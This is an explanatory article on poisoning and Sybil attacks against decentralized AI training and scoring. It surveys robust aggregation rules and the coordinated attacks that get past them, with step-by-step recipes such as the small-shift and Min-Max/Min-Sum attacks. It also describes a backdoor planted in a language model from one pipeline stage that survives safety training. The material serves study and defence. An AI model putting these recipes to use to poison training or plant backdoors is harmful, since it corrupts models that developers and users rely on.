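# Poisoning and Sybil attacks on decentralized AI training and evaluation

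## What are decentralized training and scoring, and how can participants attack them?

In decentralized training, many parties who need not know or trust one another build an artificial intelligence (AI) model together, each doing part of the computation on its own machines. In decentralized scoring, many parties, rather than one laboratory or company, judge how good a model is or how much a participant has contributed to it.

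Participants can abuse both arrangements. They can poison the model, which means corrupting it through the data or contributions they supply. One party can also mount a Sybil attack by taking part under many names to gain more influence than it should have.

### How participants share the work

Modern AI models are neural networks, very large formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training needs a cost function, which measures how far the model's answers on a set of examples fall short of the right ones. The gradient of the cost lists, for every parameter, how steeply the cost would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A gradient step moves each parameter a little in the opposite direction:

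xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · g

Here xₜ is the set of all parameters at step t, g is the gradient and γ is the step size. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

To share the work, each of n participants takes a copy of the current model, computes a gradient on its own data and sends the result to a server. Whatever a participant sends in order to change the model is its update. The server averages the updates V₁ to Vₙ and takes one step with the average:

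xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) weighted each update by the number of examples behind it, so a phone with twice as much data gets twice the weight. If every participant sends its true gradient, this weighted average equals the gradient on all the data pooled together, which makes averaging the natural choice. They noted that a real system would have to deal with clients that send corrupted updates, but they did not study that problem.

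Sending a full gradient at every step is too slow for ordinary internet connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put a single exchange at tens of minutes on a home connection for a model at the billion-parameter scale, while a datacenter completes a whole training step in under a second. In the training method *DiLoCo* (2023), each participant therefore trains its own copy of the model for H steps before sending anything. It then sends a pseudo-gradient, which is the shared model's parameters at the start of the round minus its own copy's parameters after the H steps. The participants average their pseudo-gradients much as they would average gradients. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used H = 30 for a 72-billion-parameter language model.

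An update of either kind is a long list of numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, point out that the other machines cannot check whether a participant computed it correctly from real data. They could repeat the computation, but that would defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

### Federated, internet and peer-to-peer training

In federated learning, many clients train a model together under a central server, and each keeps its raw data, mainly for privacy. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates two settings that matter a good deal for security. When the clients are phones, the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more, and may never pick the same device twice. When the clients are organizations such as hospitals or banks, there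 are typically 2 to 100 of them, and most take part in every round.

The purpose of training over the internet with volunteers or paid contributors is instead to pool graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). The data are often public web text, so there is little to keep private. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes such projects from a large company linking its own datacenters. In that case, one owner controls all the machines, so hostile participants are largely not a problem.

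Peer-to-peer training has no central server. Each participant takes a training step, then averages its model's parameters with those of a few neighbors in the network. Each participant has a slightly different copy of the model, and the copies should converge over time.

Training runs also differ in who may join. In a whitelisted run, the organizers approve each participant. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained this way, with at most 14 nodes at a time. Anyone can join a permissionless run, such as Covenant-72B, without approval. In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. Avraham and colleagues describe their 40-day run with 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, as permissionless, and it was open to the public. However, a single gatekeeper service verified the software on each incoming machine, assigned the machine its part of the model and limited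 how fast newcomers could enter.

### Decentralized scoring

Some open training runs accept updates from strangers and rely on validators to decide which ones are useful. Validators score other participants' contributions, for example by testing whether an update reduces the model's errors. These scores can determine who gets paid and whose updates enter the model, so a dishonest validator can harm training as well as misdirect payments.

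When several validators score the same work, the system has to combine their scores, and it may weight them by stake. A party's stake is the cryptocurrency tokens it locks up, which give it voting weight and which some systems can confiscate. Deposits can also discipline trainers, as in a scheme Avent and colleagues discuss, where each client deposits cryptocurrency and pays a penalty if it drops out during a round.

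Crowds can also do the scoring. On a typical public leaderboard, a visitor enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then turns many visitors' votes into a ranking. Many questions have no correct answer to check a vote against, so an odd vote may simply reflect the voter's taste.

### What attackers want, control and know

Avent and colleagues call an attack untargeted when the attacker only wants to make the model useless. In a targeted attack, the attacker plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, while the model otherwise works normally. In their example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that an image classifier learns to label them "bird". The finished model classifies ordinary pictures as well as before, but mistakes a green car for a bird when someone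 puts the mark on it. Any accuracy test will reveal a useless model, but it will usually miss a backdoor because the testers have no reason to try the input that triggers it.

Payment and rankings give people reasons to cheat that have little to do with causing damage. A participant may collect a reward by copying someone else's update or submitting a fake one. A developer may want its own model to rank higher on a leaderboard than it deserves, or a rival's to rank lower.

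An attacker's options also depend on what it controls. The most restricted attacker can alter only training data, for instance by changing labels, and must let the normal software compute the update. An attacker with full control of its machine can submit any update. Since poisoned data take effect only through the updates they produce, a defense that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands poisoned data. Avent and colleagues conjectured that data poisoning is the weaker attack, but knew of no proof. They also noted that far more clients may be able to poison data than to tamper with updates, so data poisoning could still be more practical.

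Much of the research assumes the worst case, in which some participants are Byzantine. The term comes from distributed computing and describes a participant that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault such as a broken memory chip, and may coordinate with others. By convention, n is the number of participants and f is the number that are Byzantine.

In some systems, an attacker's position matters as much as its updates. In the *Agora* run, no participant held the whole model. The designers split it into seven consecutive stages, and each machine computed one stage and passed its results to the next. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that the usual defenses do not carry over to a single chain of stages. Each stage receives values only from the one before it, so it has nothing to compare them with.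 Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) demonstrated an attack on such a chain in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, which covers the later phase of training, when developers adapt an already trained language model. An attacker controlling one intermediate stage, with no access to the dataset or the rest of the model, planted a backdoor that still worked in 60% of cases after safety training. *Agora* had several copies of each stage, which would allow some comparison between copies, but each batch of data passed through only one machine per stage.

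An attacker can also acquire identities, stake, votes and more time to attack. Someone with a single phone may get one chance to send a bad update in a whole federated run, while a bank or hospital in a small consortium can send one in every round and adjust its attack as the model changes.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. In federated learning, the server sends participants the current model to train, so an attacker normally has the parameters, or at least a slightly old version of them. The honest participants' updates are harder to get but more useful, because they let the attacker shape a harmful update to have the same size and spread as the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine participants see every honest update, know the formula the server uses to combine updates, and work together. This assumption is pessimistic for phones, where an attacker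 would have to estimate the honest updates from its own data. It is more realistic for Covenant-72B, whose participants put their pseudo-gradients in online storage that all the others could read.

### Why the plain average fails

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine participant can make the average come out at any value it likes. Suppose that the attacker is participant n and wants the average to equal some target U. It sends

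Vₙ = n · U − (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

When the server adds up all the updates, the honest ones cancel out and n · U remains. Division by n gives U.

If nine honest participants each send an update of 1 for a parameter, and a tenth participant wants the average to be −5, the attacker sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59. The sum is then 9 − 59 = −50, and the average is −5. The attacker can do this separately for each of a model's billions of parameters. Adding honest participants doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can send a larger number. Weighting the updates doesn't prevent it either, because the proof covers every formula that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights and adds them up, including the one that weights phones by their data.

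To produce U exactly, the attacker must know the sum of the honest updates. Without it, the attacker can still wreck the model by sending an enormous update in a random direction.

An update of −59 among nine updates of 1 is easy to spot, and a server can reject or shrink any update above a certain size. If that limit is c, one participant among n can contribute at most c/n to the average. This limits an attacker's influence, but the limit rises with the number of participants the attacker controls. It also doesn't stop harmful updates of ordinary size. More elaborate formulas, known as robust aggregation rules, are designed to do better.

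### Coordination and the counting of participants

A rule that stops one attacker may fail against two who cooperate. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a server that picks the one update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, instead of averaging all the updates. This is always the update nearest to the average. With nine honest updates of 1 and one outlier, the average moves one tenth of the way toward the outlier, so the honest updates remain much nearer to the average and the server picks one of them.

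Now suppose two of the ten participants are Byzantine. The first sends 91, which the server won't select, and the second sends 11. The eight honest updates add up to 8, so the total is 110 and the average is 11. The server picks the second attacker's update because it equals the average. Neither attacker could have done this alone, since the second needed the first to shift the average to 11.

Attackers can collude without being present at the same time. Avent and colleagues distinguish collusion within one round from collusion across rounds, in which earlier participants prepare the attack for later ones. A server that examines each round separately could miss collusion across rounds.

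Defenses against groups of attackers therefore require a limit on the share of participants who are Byzantine, often less than half and sometimes stricter. A defense's breakdown point is the share of Byzantine participants at which no guarantee is possible any more. Whether a run stays within the limit depends on what counts as a participant. Suppose that 100 honest people join an open run with one account each, and one attacker registers 100 accounts. If the server counts each account as a participant, f is 100 and n is 200, so the run fails the requirement that fewer than half be Byzantine, even though only one of the 101 people is hostile.

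John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* is about networks that store files or run computations on several strangers' machines for safety. Brian Zill, his colleague at Microsoft Research, suggested the name "Sybil attack". The paper distinguishes entities, the actual parties, from identities, the names under which they appear. A remote computer sees only identities. If a system can tolerate a share φ of bad identities, and each bad entity can present g of them, the system can tolerate only a share φ/g of bad entities. For example, if a training run can survive with a tenth of its accounts under hostile control, and each attacker can keep up ten accounts, the run can tolerate only about one hostile party in a hundred.

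If voting weight depends on staked tokens, an attacker gains no voting weight by splitting the same tokens across a hundred accounts. But the condition then applies to tokens rather than people, so one wealthy party can break it with a single account.

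## How do robust aggregation rules work?

A robust aggregation rule limits how far a minority of Byzantine participants can move the combined update, without requiring the server to identify them.

Suppose seven participants each send a value for one parameter. The five honest ones send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. Two attackers send 100 each, and the average of all seven jumps to 29.3. The median, which is the middle of the seven sorted values, is 1.1. For a trimmed mean, the server drops the two smallest and two largest values and averages the remaining 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which also gives 1.1.

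If the attackers instead each send 1.2, a value that an honest participant also sent, the median and the trimmed mean are still 1.1. Neither value is an outlier, but adding two values at the top of the list shifts its middle upward. The plain average would be 1.06, closer to the honest average than the result of either robust rule. If the attackers push downward, they can bring the median and the trimmed mean to 0.9 but no lower, so the rules limit the shift without eliminating it.

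### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, applied both rules to whole updates, one parameter at a time. If Vᵢ[k] is the number that participant i sends for parameter k, the coordinate-wise median is

g[k] = median of V₁[k], V₂[k], …, Vₙ[k]

for each of the model's d parameters. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

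g[k] = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) · n)

Both rules need fewer than half of the participants to be Byzantine, since a majority could occupy the middle of every sorted list. The trimmed mean also needs β to be at least f/n, so the server has to guess the number of attackers in advance, which the median doesn't require. Guessing too low leaves attackers' values in the average, while guessing too high discards honest participants' values. Neither rule takes much more computation than the plain average, with work growing as n · d for the median and n · d · log n for the trimmed mean.

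Yin and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy an attack must cost. In their setting, every participant holds s examples drawn from the same source, and a share α of the participants is Byzantine. They showed that no method can guarantee an error in the learned parameters below the order of

(1/√s) · (α + 1/√n)

The 1/√n term is ordinary sampling error, which exists without any attack, and α is the error the attackers add. With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, both terms equal 0.1, so ignoring constants, the attackers roughly double the error. More data per participant shrinks the whole expression, because honest updates lie closer together and leave less room between them for malicious updates.

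The trimmed mean reaches this limit when the cost function is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The median also reaches it if each participant holds at least about as many examples as there are participants. Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped cost functions, so for them the guarantee is only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, which may not be the best model.

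### Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median

The median can combine one participant's value for the first parameter with another's for the second, so the result may resemble nobody's update. Krum compares whole updates and picks one of them. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. Two cooperating attackers can defeat a server that picks the update closest to all the others, so Krum leaves remote updates out of the comparison. The server gives each update a score:

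s(i) = sum of ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Vᵢ

Here ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² is the squared distance between two updates, the sum of their squared differences over all d parameters. The server then applies the update with the lowest score.

In the seven-value example, each score covers three neighbors. An attacker's 100 is at distance zero from the other 100, but its next two neighbors must be honest, so its score is about 19,500. The values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.06, and the server picks the one from the lowest-numbered participant. If the attackers send 1.2 instead, three updates equal 1.2, each with a score of only 0.01, and the server picks 1.2. Krum's result is then twice as far from the honest average as the median's was.

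Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for 2f + 2 < n. Under that condition, there are too few other Byzantine updates to fill a Byzantine update's neighborhood, so its score depends partly on its distance to honest updates. An honest update has f + 1 updates outside its neighborhood. At least one of those is honest and lies farther away than any neighbor, Byzantine or not. The distances among honest updates therefore limit every honest update's score, and an attacker's update must score at least as low to be selected.

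The server must compute the distance between every pair of updates, so the amount of computation grows with n² · d. The more obvious method, examining every group of n − f updates and choosing the most tightly packed one, would take far more computation. With 100 participants (n) and 20 attackers (f), there are more than 10²⁰ such groups.

Krum's guarantee also depends on how accurate the honest updates are. For 20 participants, four of them Byzantine, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be typically less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Participants can reduce this distance by computing each update on more examples. But the gradient shrinks as training nears a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. The proof therefore shows only that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Inside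 that region, attackers can exploit the noise in the honest updates to bias the server's choice of update.

Using a single update also loses the main benefit of having many participants, which is that their random errors cancel out in an average. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which deals with training among hospitals, follows the original experiments and sets m = n − f, which is five in the seven-value example. If the attackers send 100, the server averages the five honest updates and gets 1.0. If they send 1.2, it gets 1.12 or 1.14, depending on how it breaks a tie.

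Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this one-pass version is provably robust. Practitioners still came to prefer it to Krum because it did better in experiments. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof of its robustness.

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

z = the point that minimizes ‖z − V₁‖ + ‖z − V₂‖ + … + ‖z − Vₙ‖

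If the distances were squared, the solution would be the plain average. Without the squares, every update has the same influence on z regardless of its distance, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a number a hundred times larger. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it gives 1.1 in both versions of the example. It also works as long as fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine.

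No direct formula exists for z in several dimensions. The server can approximate it with the Weiszfeld algorithm, which starts from a guess, averages the updates with weights inversely proportional to their distance from the guess, and repeats with that average as the new guess. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) states that each step takes computation proportional to n, about the same as a plain average, and uses several steps.

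### Why millions of parameters make the problem harder

Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates typically differ from the true gradient by 0.01 in each. The squared differences add up to 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, so an honest update is typically at a distance of 10 from the true gradient, even though no single number in it is far off. An attacker can copy the honest average for every parameter except one, and change that one by 10. That change is a thousand times the normal variation, but the update is no farther from the true gradient than an honest one. Krum can therefore select it, because Krum uses only total distances.

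In general, the room for such a change grows with √d. For a model of 72 billion parameters, √d is about 268,000.

El Mhamdi and colleagues drew attention to this weakness in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), and used it to make Krum fail on two small image-recognition tasks. They proposed a two-step rule called Bulyan to close the gap:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winning update aside, and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
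2. For each parameter separately, it discards 2f extreme values among the selected updates and averages the n − 4f that remain.

An update with one enormous number may survive the first step, but the second removes that number. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, a stricter limit on attackers than Krum's or the median's. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) explains that this limit leaves enough updates for every run of Krum and an honest majority among those that reach the second step. With 100 participants, Bulyan tolerates 24 attackers, while Krum tolerates 48 and the median 49. With seven participants, Bulyan tolerates only one, so it offers no guarantee in the example above. Its computation grows with n² · d, as Krum's does.

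Rules that treat each parameter separately are safe against one enormous number, but small shifts in every parameter can still add up. If the median is off by 0.1 in each of a million parameters, the whole update is off by a distance of 100. This error is not alarming in itself, because the distances between honest updates also grow with the number of parameters, but a better rule might avoid it.

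According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if honest updates vary by at most σ along any one direction, the best possible error is of the order of σ√ε, where ε is the Byzantine share. This error does not depend on the number of parameters, d. In the worst case, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can be off by σ√(εd), which is a thousand times more for a million parameters, though actual updates may behave better. Yin and colleagues had already warned that their error rates might not be optimal in d.

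Spectral methods look for directions in which the updates vary suspiciously much, and they can do better in high dimensions. However, the computation they need grows faster than linearly with d, a serious drawback when d is in the billions. Bulyan's second step is a trimmed mean, so it also leaves room for small shifts in every parameter, which the attack in *A Little Is Enough* exploits.

### What the proofs guarantee

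Yin and colleagues remark that a server which always outputs zero is immune to every attack, but its model learns nothing. A useful definition therefore has to measure how close the result stays to the honest average. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave the one that most later work builds on. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and for every group S of n − f of them,

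‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²

where V̄ is the average of the updates in S and the sum runs over S. The expression after κ is the variance of the group, a measure of its spread. In other words, the error is at most √κ times the spread of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every possible group because the server does not know which one is honest.

In the seven-value example, the honest values have a variance of 0.02. The median differs from their average by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01 and the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.5. When the attackers send 1.2, Krum's squared error is 0.04 and its ratio is 2. The robustness coefficient κ must be at least as large as the largest ratio that any set of inputs can produce.

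No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, with n = 7 and f = 2, suppose five participants send 0 and two send 1. If the five are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so a robust rule has to return 0. But the two who sent 1 could be honest, and two of the zeros could come from attackers. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so the rule still returns 0. The honest values are now 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The squared error is 0.16, so κ must be at least 0.16/0.24, or two thirds, which equals f/(n − 2f).

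This minimum rises steeply as attackers approach half of the participants. It is 0.125 when 10% are Byzantine, 0.75 at 30% and 24.5 at 49%. No finite bound exists at 50%, which is therefore the breakdown point of even the best rule.

The table compares the rules, where r is f/(n − 2f). The coefficients come from Allouah and colleagues and omit constant factors, so they show how each rule behaves as f changes but not its exact error. Their comparison does not include Bulyan.

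| Rule | Most attackers tolerated when n = 100 | Computing cost grows with | Coefficient κ | κ when n = 100 and f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 49 | n · d | (1 + r)² | 1.27 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 49 | n · d · log n | r(1 + r) | 0.14 |
| Geometric median | 49 | n · d per step | (1 + r)² | 1.27 |
| Krum | 48 | n² · d | 1 + r | 1.13 |
| Bulyan | 24 | n² · d | – | – |
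| Best possible | 49 | – | r | 0.125 |

Only the trimmed mean comes close to the minimum when attackers are few. With no attackers, it trims nothing and becomes the plain average. The other three differ from the average even when everyone is honest, so their coefficients never fall much below 1, and their error can be about as large as the spread of the honest updates. Allouah and colleagues reduce these coefficients to the same order as the minimum by first applying nearest-neighbor mixing.

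Bareilles and colleagues calculated bounds with the constants included. For 100 participants and ten attackers, their formulas put Krum's true coefficient between 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's, with m = 90, between 0.5 and 2.6. These bounds suggest that Multi-Krum is better in this case, but they don't prove it because the ranges overlap.

The coefficient also determines how well the finished model can do. Allouah and colleagues considered training in which every participant computes its gradient on all of its data. After T steps, the gradient of the honest participants' average cost satisfies

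‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · Δ/T

G² bounds how much honest gradients differ because the participants hold different data, L bounds how quickly a gradient can change, and Δ is the gap between the initial cost and its minimum. Only the second term shrinks as training goes on. If all honest participants hold the same data, G is zero and the attackers can only delay training. In practice, participants compute gradients on small random samples, which adds noise that attackers can exploit. The guarantee also covers only the average cost on honest data, so it does not rule out a backdoor that barely changes this average.

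### Use on language models

For large models, the arithmetic takes little compute compared with training. With 20 participants and 72 billion parameters, Krum computes 190 distances, or about 14 trillion squared differences. This is about as much work as training the model on a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token.

Researchers have so far tried the classical rules mainly on small language models. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) combined the geometric median with Muon, a recent method for turning gradients into training steps that has worked well on language models. They trained a language model with 38 million parameters, about 1/1,900 the size of Covenant-72B, on simple children's stories in a simulated network. Under attack, the model predicted text better when trained with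 Muon than with two older methods. In a separate controlled comparison, the geometric median did substantially better than plain averaging against an attack of limited size. They did not test whether the advantage holds at the scale of a modern model.

To adapt existing models, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that filters updates. It compares the participants' updates with one another and with earlier versions of the model, then gives suspicious updates less weight. The researchers tested it on two families of open language models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2. Participants used LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices and so keeps updates far smaller than the full model. Accuracy on two text-classification datasets was 1.21% higher than with existing defenses,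 and the model's uncertainty about its answers fell by considerably more. The accuracy gain is modest, given that the method gives up a rule with a proven bound.

Lidin and colleagues instead defended Covenant-72B, the largest open run, with a validator system called Gauntlet. They paired it with SparseLoCo, a training method described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). To save bandwidth, each SparseLoCo participant sends only the few percent of its pseudo-gradient with the largest changes. An exchange for an 8-billion-parameter model then takes 12 seconds on average.

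Compression of this kind works poorly with a coordinate-wise median. A missing value counts as zero, so if fewer than half of the participants send a value for a parameter, its median is zero. Most of the model would then stop learning, even with no attackers. The server could instead take the median of only the values it receives, but then a few attackers could form a majority for any parameter that few honest participants had chosen.

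The usual aggregation rules fail when a training run splits the model into a chain of stages. For these runs, *SENTINEL* (2026) puts verifier nodes between the stages. The nodes keep running averages of the values that pass through and flag sudden deviations from them.

Training on human preferences poses a more basic problem, because honest participants may disagree. *Vision Paper* (2026), on adapting language models across many parties, gives the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions. Its updates could look the same as those of an attacker spreading medical misinformation, and neither Krum nor the median could separate the two.

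Decentralized scoring avoids the difficulties of aggregating millions of parameters, because each score is a single number. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) uses the median and the trimmed mean to combine several evaluators' scores for a language model's answer. These rules still require most evaluators to be honest, and even then a dishonest minority can shift the result within the range of the honest scores.

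## How do coordinated attackers get past median-style rules?

Robust aggregation rules limit an attacker's influence to some multiple of the spread among honest updates. Coordinated attackers can all push to that limit in the same direction in every round. From 2019 on, researchers used this principle to build attacks that cut image classifiers' accuracy by half or more, although each malicious update looked ordinary.

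### Small shifts that look like noise

In *A Little Is Enough*, all the attackers send the same update. For each parameter, they take the average honest value and add z standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how far honest values typically lie from the average. A larger z does more damage but is easier to notice. The attackers therefore choose z so that they and the few honest participants with even higher values together form a majority, which puts the attackers' value in the middle of the sorted list.

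1. A majority of n participants is n/2 + 1, rounded down, so f attackers need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest supporters.
2. The attackers take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution that lies below μ + zσ.
3. For each parameter, every attacker sends μ + zσ.

With 50 participants, 24 of them attackers, a majority is 26, so the attackers need two of the other participants as supporters. The remaining share of participants is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. Ten attackers would need 16 supporters, so the share would be 0.68 and z would be about 0.47.

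These values are somewhat too high. The formula, as first posted in February 2019, divides by all n participants, although only the n − f honest ones can be supporters. Of 26 honest participants, only about one will send a value beyond 1.75σ. Dividing by the number of honest participants instead gives a z of 1.43 for 24 attackers and 0.25 for ten.

If all participants draw their data from the same source, the attackers can estimate μ and σ by computing honest updates on their own data, without seeing anyone else's update.

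The same update gets past Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbors. Honest updates deviate from the average in different random directions, so in a model with d parameters, the squared distance between two of them is typically 2dσ². The squared distance between an attacker's update and an honest one is typically (1 + z²)dσ², which is no larger when z is at most 1. The attackers' updates are also at distance zero from one another, so they tend to get the best scores. Bulyan runs Krum and then a trimmed mean, and the attack works on both steps.

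*A Little Is Enough* tested the attack on CIFAR10, a standard set of small color pictures in ten classes, with 51 participants, about 20% of them attackers, and z set to 1. Without an attack, the model classified 59.6% of the test pictures correctly. The attack reduced this accuracy by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a trimmed mean. These must be relative reductions, since 59.6% cannot fall by 66 points, so the remaining accuracies were about 20%, 29% and 33%. Under Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of the participants were attackers.

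The formula gives a z of only about 0.5 for ten attackers among 51. The attack worked with twice that value, so it does not depend on capturing the median exactly.

Plain averaging did best, with a reduction of 28%. If a fifth of the participants shift their values by σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ. But this doesn't justify going back to averaging, because one attacker could send an enormous update while the others keep sending small ones.

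A shift does more harm when honest participants disagree more. When every participant shifted by one standard deviation and the server simply averaged the updates, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR10, but only from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. MNIST is an easier task on which honest updates agree more closely, so one standard deviation is a smaller change. In its abstract, the published version of *A Little Is Enough* gives high enough variance among honest gradients as a condition of the attack.

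### Turning the step around

A small training step lowers the loss if the inner product of the combined update and the true gradient is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. The inner product is the sum, over all parameters, of the two vectors' values multiplied together, so it is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, designed an attack that makes the inner product negative. The attackers, who can see the honest updates, all send the honest average multiplied by −ε.

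An attack on the median should use a large ε. Suppose three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, an honest value with the opposite sign to the honest average, so the model moves the wrong way.

Krum would reject such large values, so the attackers make ε small. In another example from Xie and colleagues, six honest values between 0 and 0.5 average 0.22, and three attackers each send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the attackers' values are identical and close to the lowest honest values.

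The attack becomes easier as the gradient shrinks late in training. For 25 participants, 12 of them attackers, the proof for the median applies once the gradient is below about 0.29σ for every parameter. In CIFAR10 tests with those numbers, training under the median failed for every positive ε tried. With 11 attackers, Krum failed when ε was 1 or less but withstood the attack when ε was large.

This also explains why earlier tests looked reassuring. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a very long reversed update, which Krum can handle. The attackers in Yin and colleagues' test flipped the labels of their training data, which probably scattered their values on both sides of the honest ones rather than on one side.

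A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough*, playing devil's advocate, asked whether such findings were a tautology, since defenses naturally fail when their assumptions don't hold. The objection has some force for Krum, whose proof requires the noise to be small compared with the gradient, but less for the median, whose error stays within the proven bound during these attacks. Without disputing the earlier theorems, Xie and colleagues argued that limiting the distance from the true gradient is too weak a guarantee, because even a small error can reverse a small gradient.

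### Searching for the worst update that still passes

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) replaces the fixed recipe with a search. The attackers first work out which way each parameter would move without an attack, then push the combined model as far as possible the other way. Against Krum, they shift every parameter of the current model by λ in the opposite direction and halve λ until Krum would select the result. One attacker sends that model, and the rest send nearly identical ones to give it close neighbors. Against the median and the trimmed mean, they send values just above the highest honest value or just below the lowest, whichever does more damage.

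Fang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 100 participants, 20 of them attackers who knew the aggregation rule but not the honest participants' updates. The attack raised the classifier's error rate from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 28% under the median and from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean. When the attackers also knew the honest updates, the error rates reached 77%, 32% and 23%. The error rates barely rose when the attackers instead sent random values with the same spread as the honest ones, so the damage comes from the common direction of the malicious updates.

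The attack worked less well when the attackers guessed the rule wrongly. An attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), got around this with two attacks that require no knowledge of the rule. Both send

V̄ + γ · p

where V̄ is the average honest update, p is a fixed harmful direction, such as the opposite of V̄, and γ is as large as a constraint allows. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the Min-Sum attack, its squared distances to all honest updates may add up to no more than the largest such sum for an honest update.

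The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a CIFAR10 model lost under each attack when 20% of the 50 participants were attackers who knew all the honest updates. "Directed search" is Fang and colleagues' attack. "Tailored" is a version of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack that increases γ as far as the targeted rule allows.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Small shift (μ + zσ) | Directed search | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored |
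|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 9.9 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 33.8 | 12.3 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 20.7 | 12.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The tailored attack cut accuracy under Krum to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, even when only 5% of participants were attackers. Min-Sum keeps the malicious update closer to the honest average, so it works better against Krum and Bulyan, which select updates by distance. Min-Max allows a larger shift and does more harm under the trimmed mean.

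Keeping the aggregation rule and the honest updates secret protects a server very little. Attackers who knew neither still lowered accuracy by 39.5 points against the median with Min-Sum, and by 38.7 points against the trimmed mean with Min-Max. They do have to choose the direction p well. Against Krum on MNIST, pointing away from the honest average made the final model more accurate than it was without an attack.

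### How attackers exploit high dimension

Much of these attacks' strength comes from the number of parameters. In a model with a million parameters, an honest update is typically 1,000σ from the average. An attacker who shifts every parameter by 0.47σ is only 470σ from the average, closer than a typical honest participant. When the server averages the updates, the honest deviations largely cancel out because they point in random directions, but the attackers' shifts are identical and add up.

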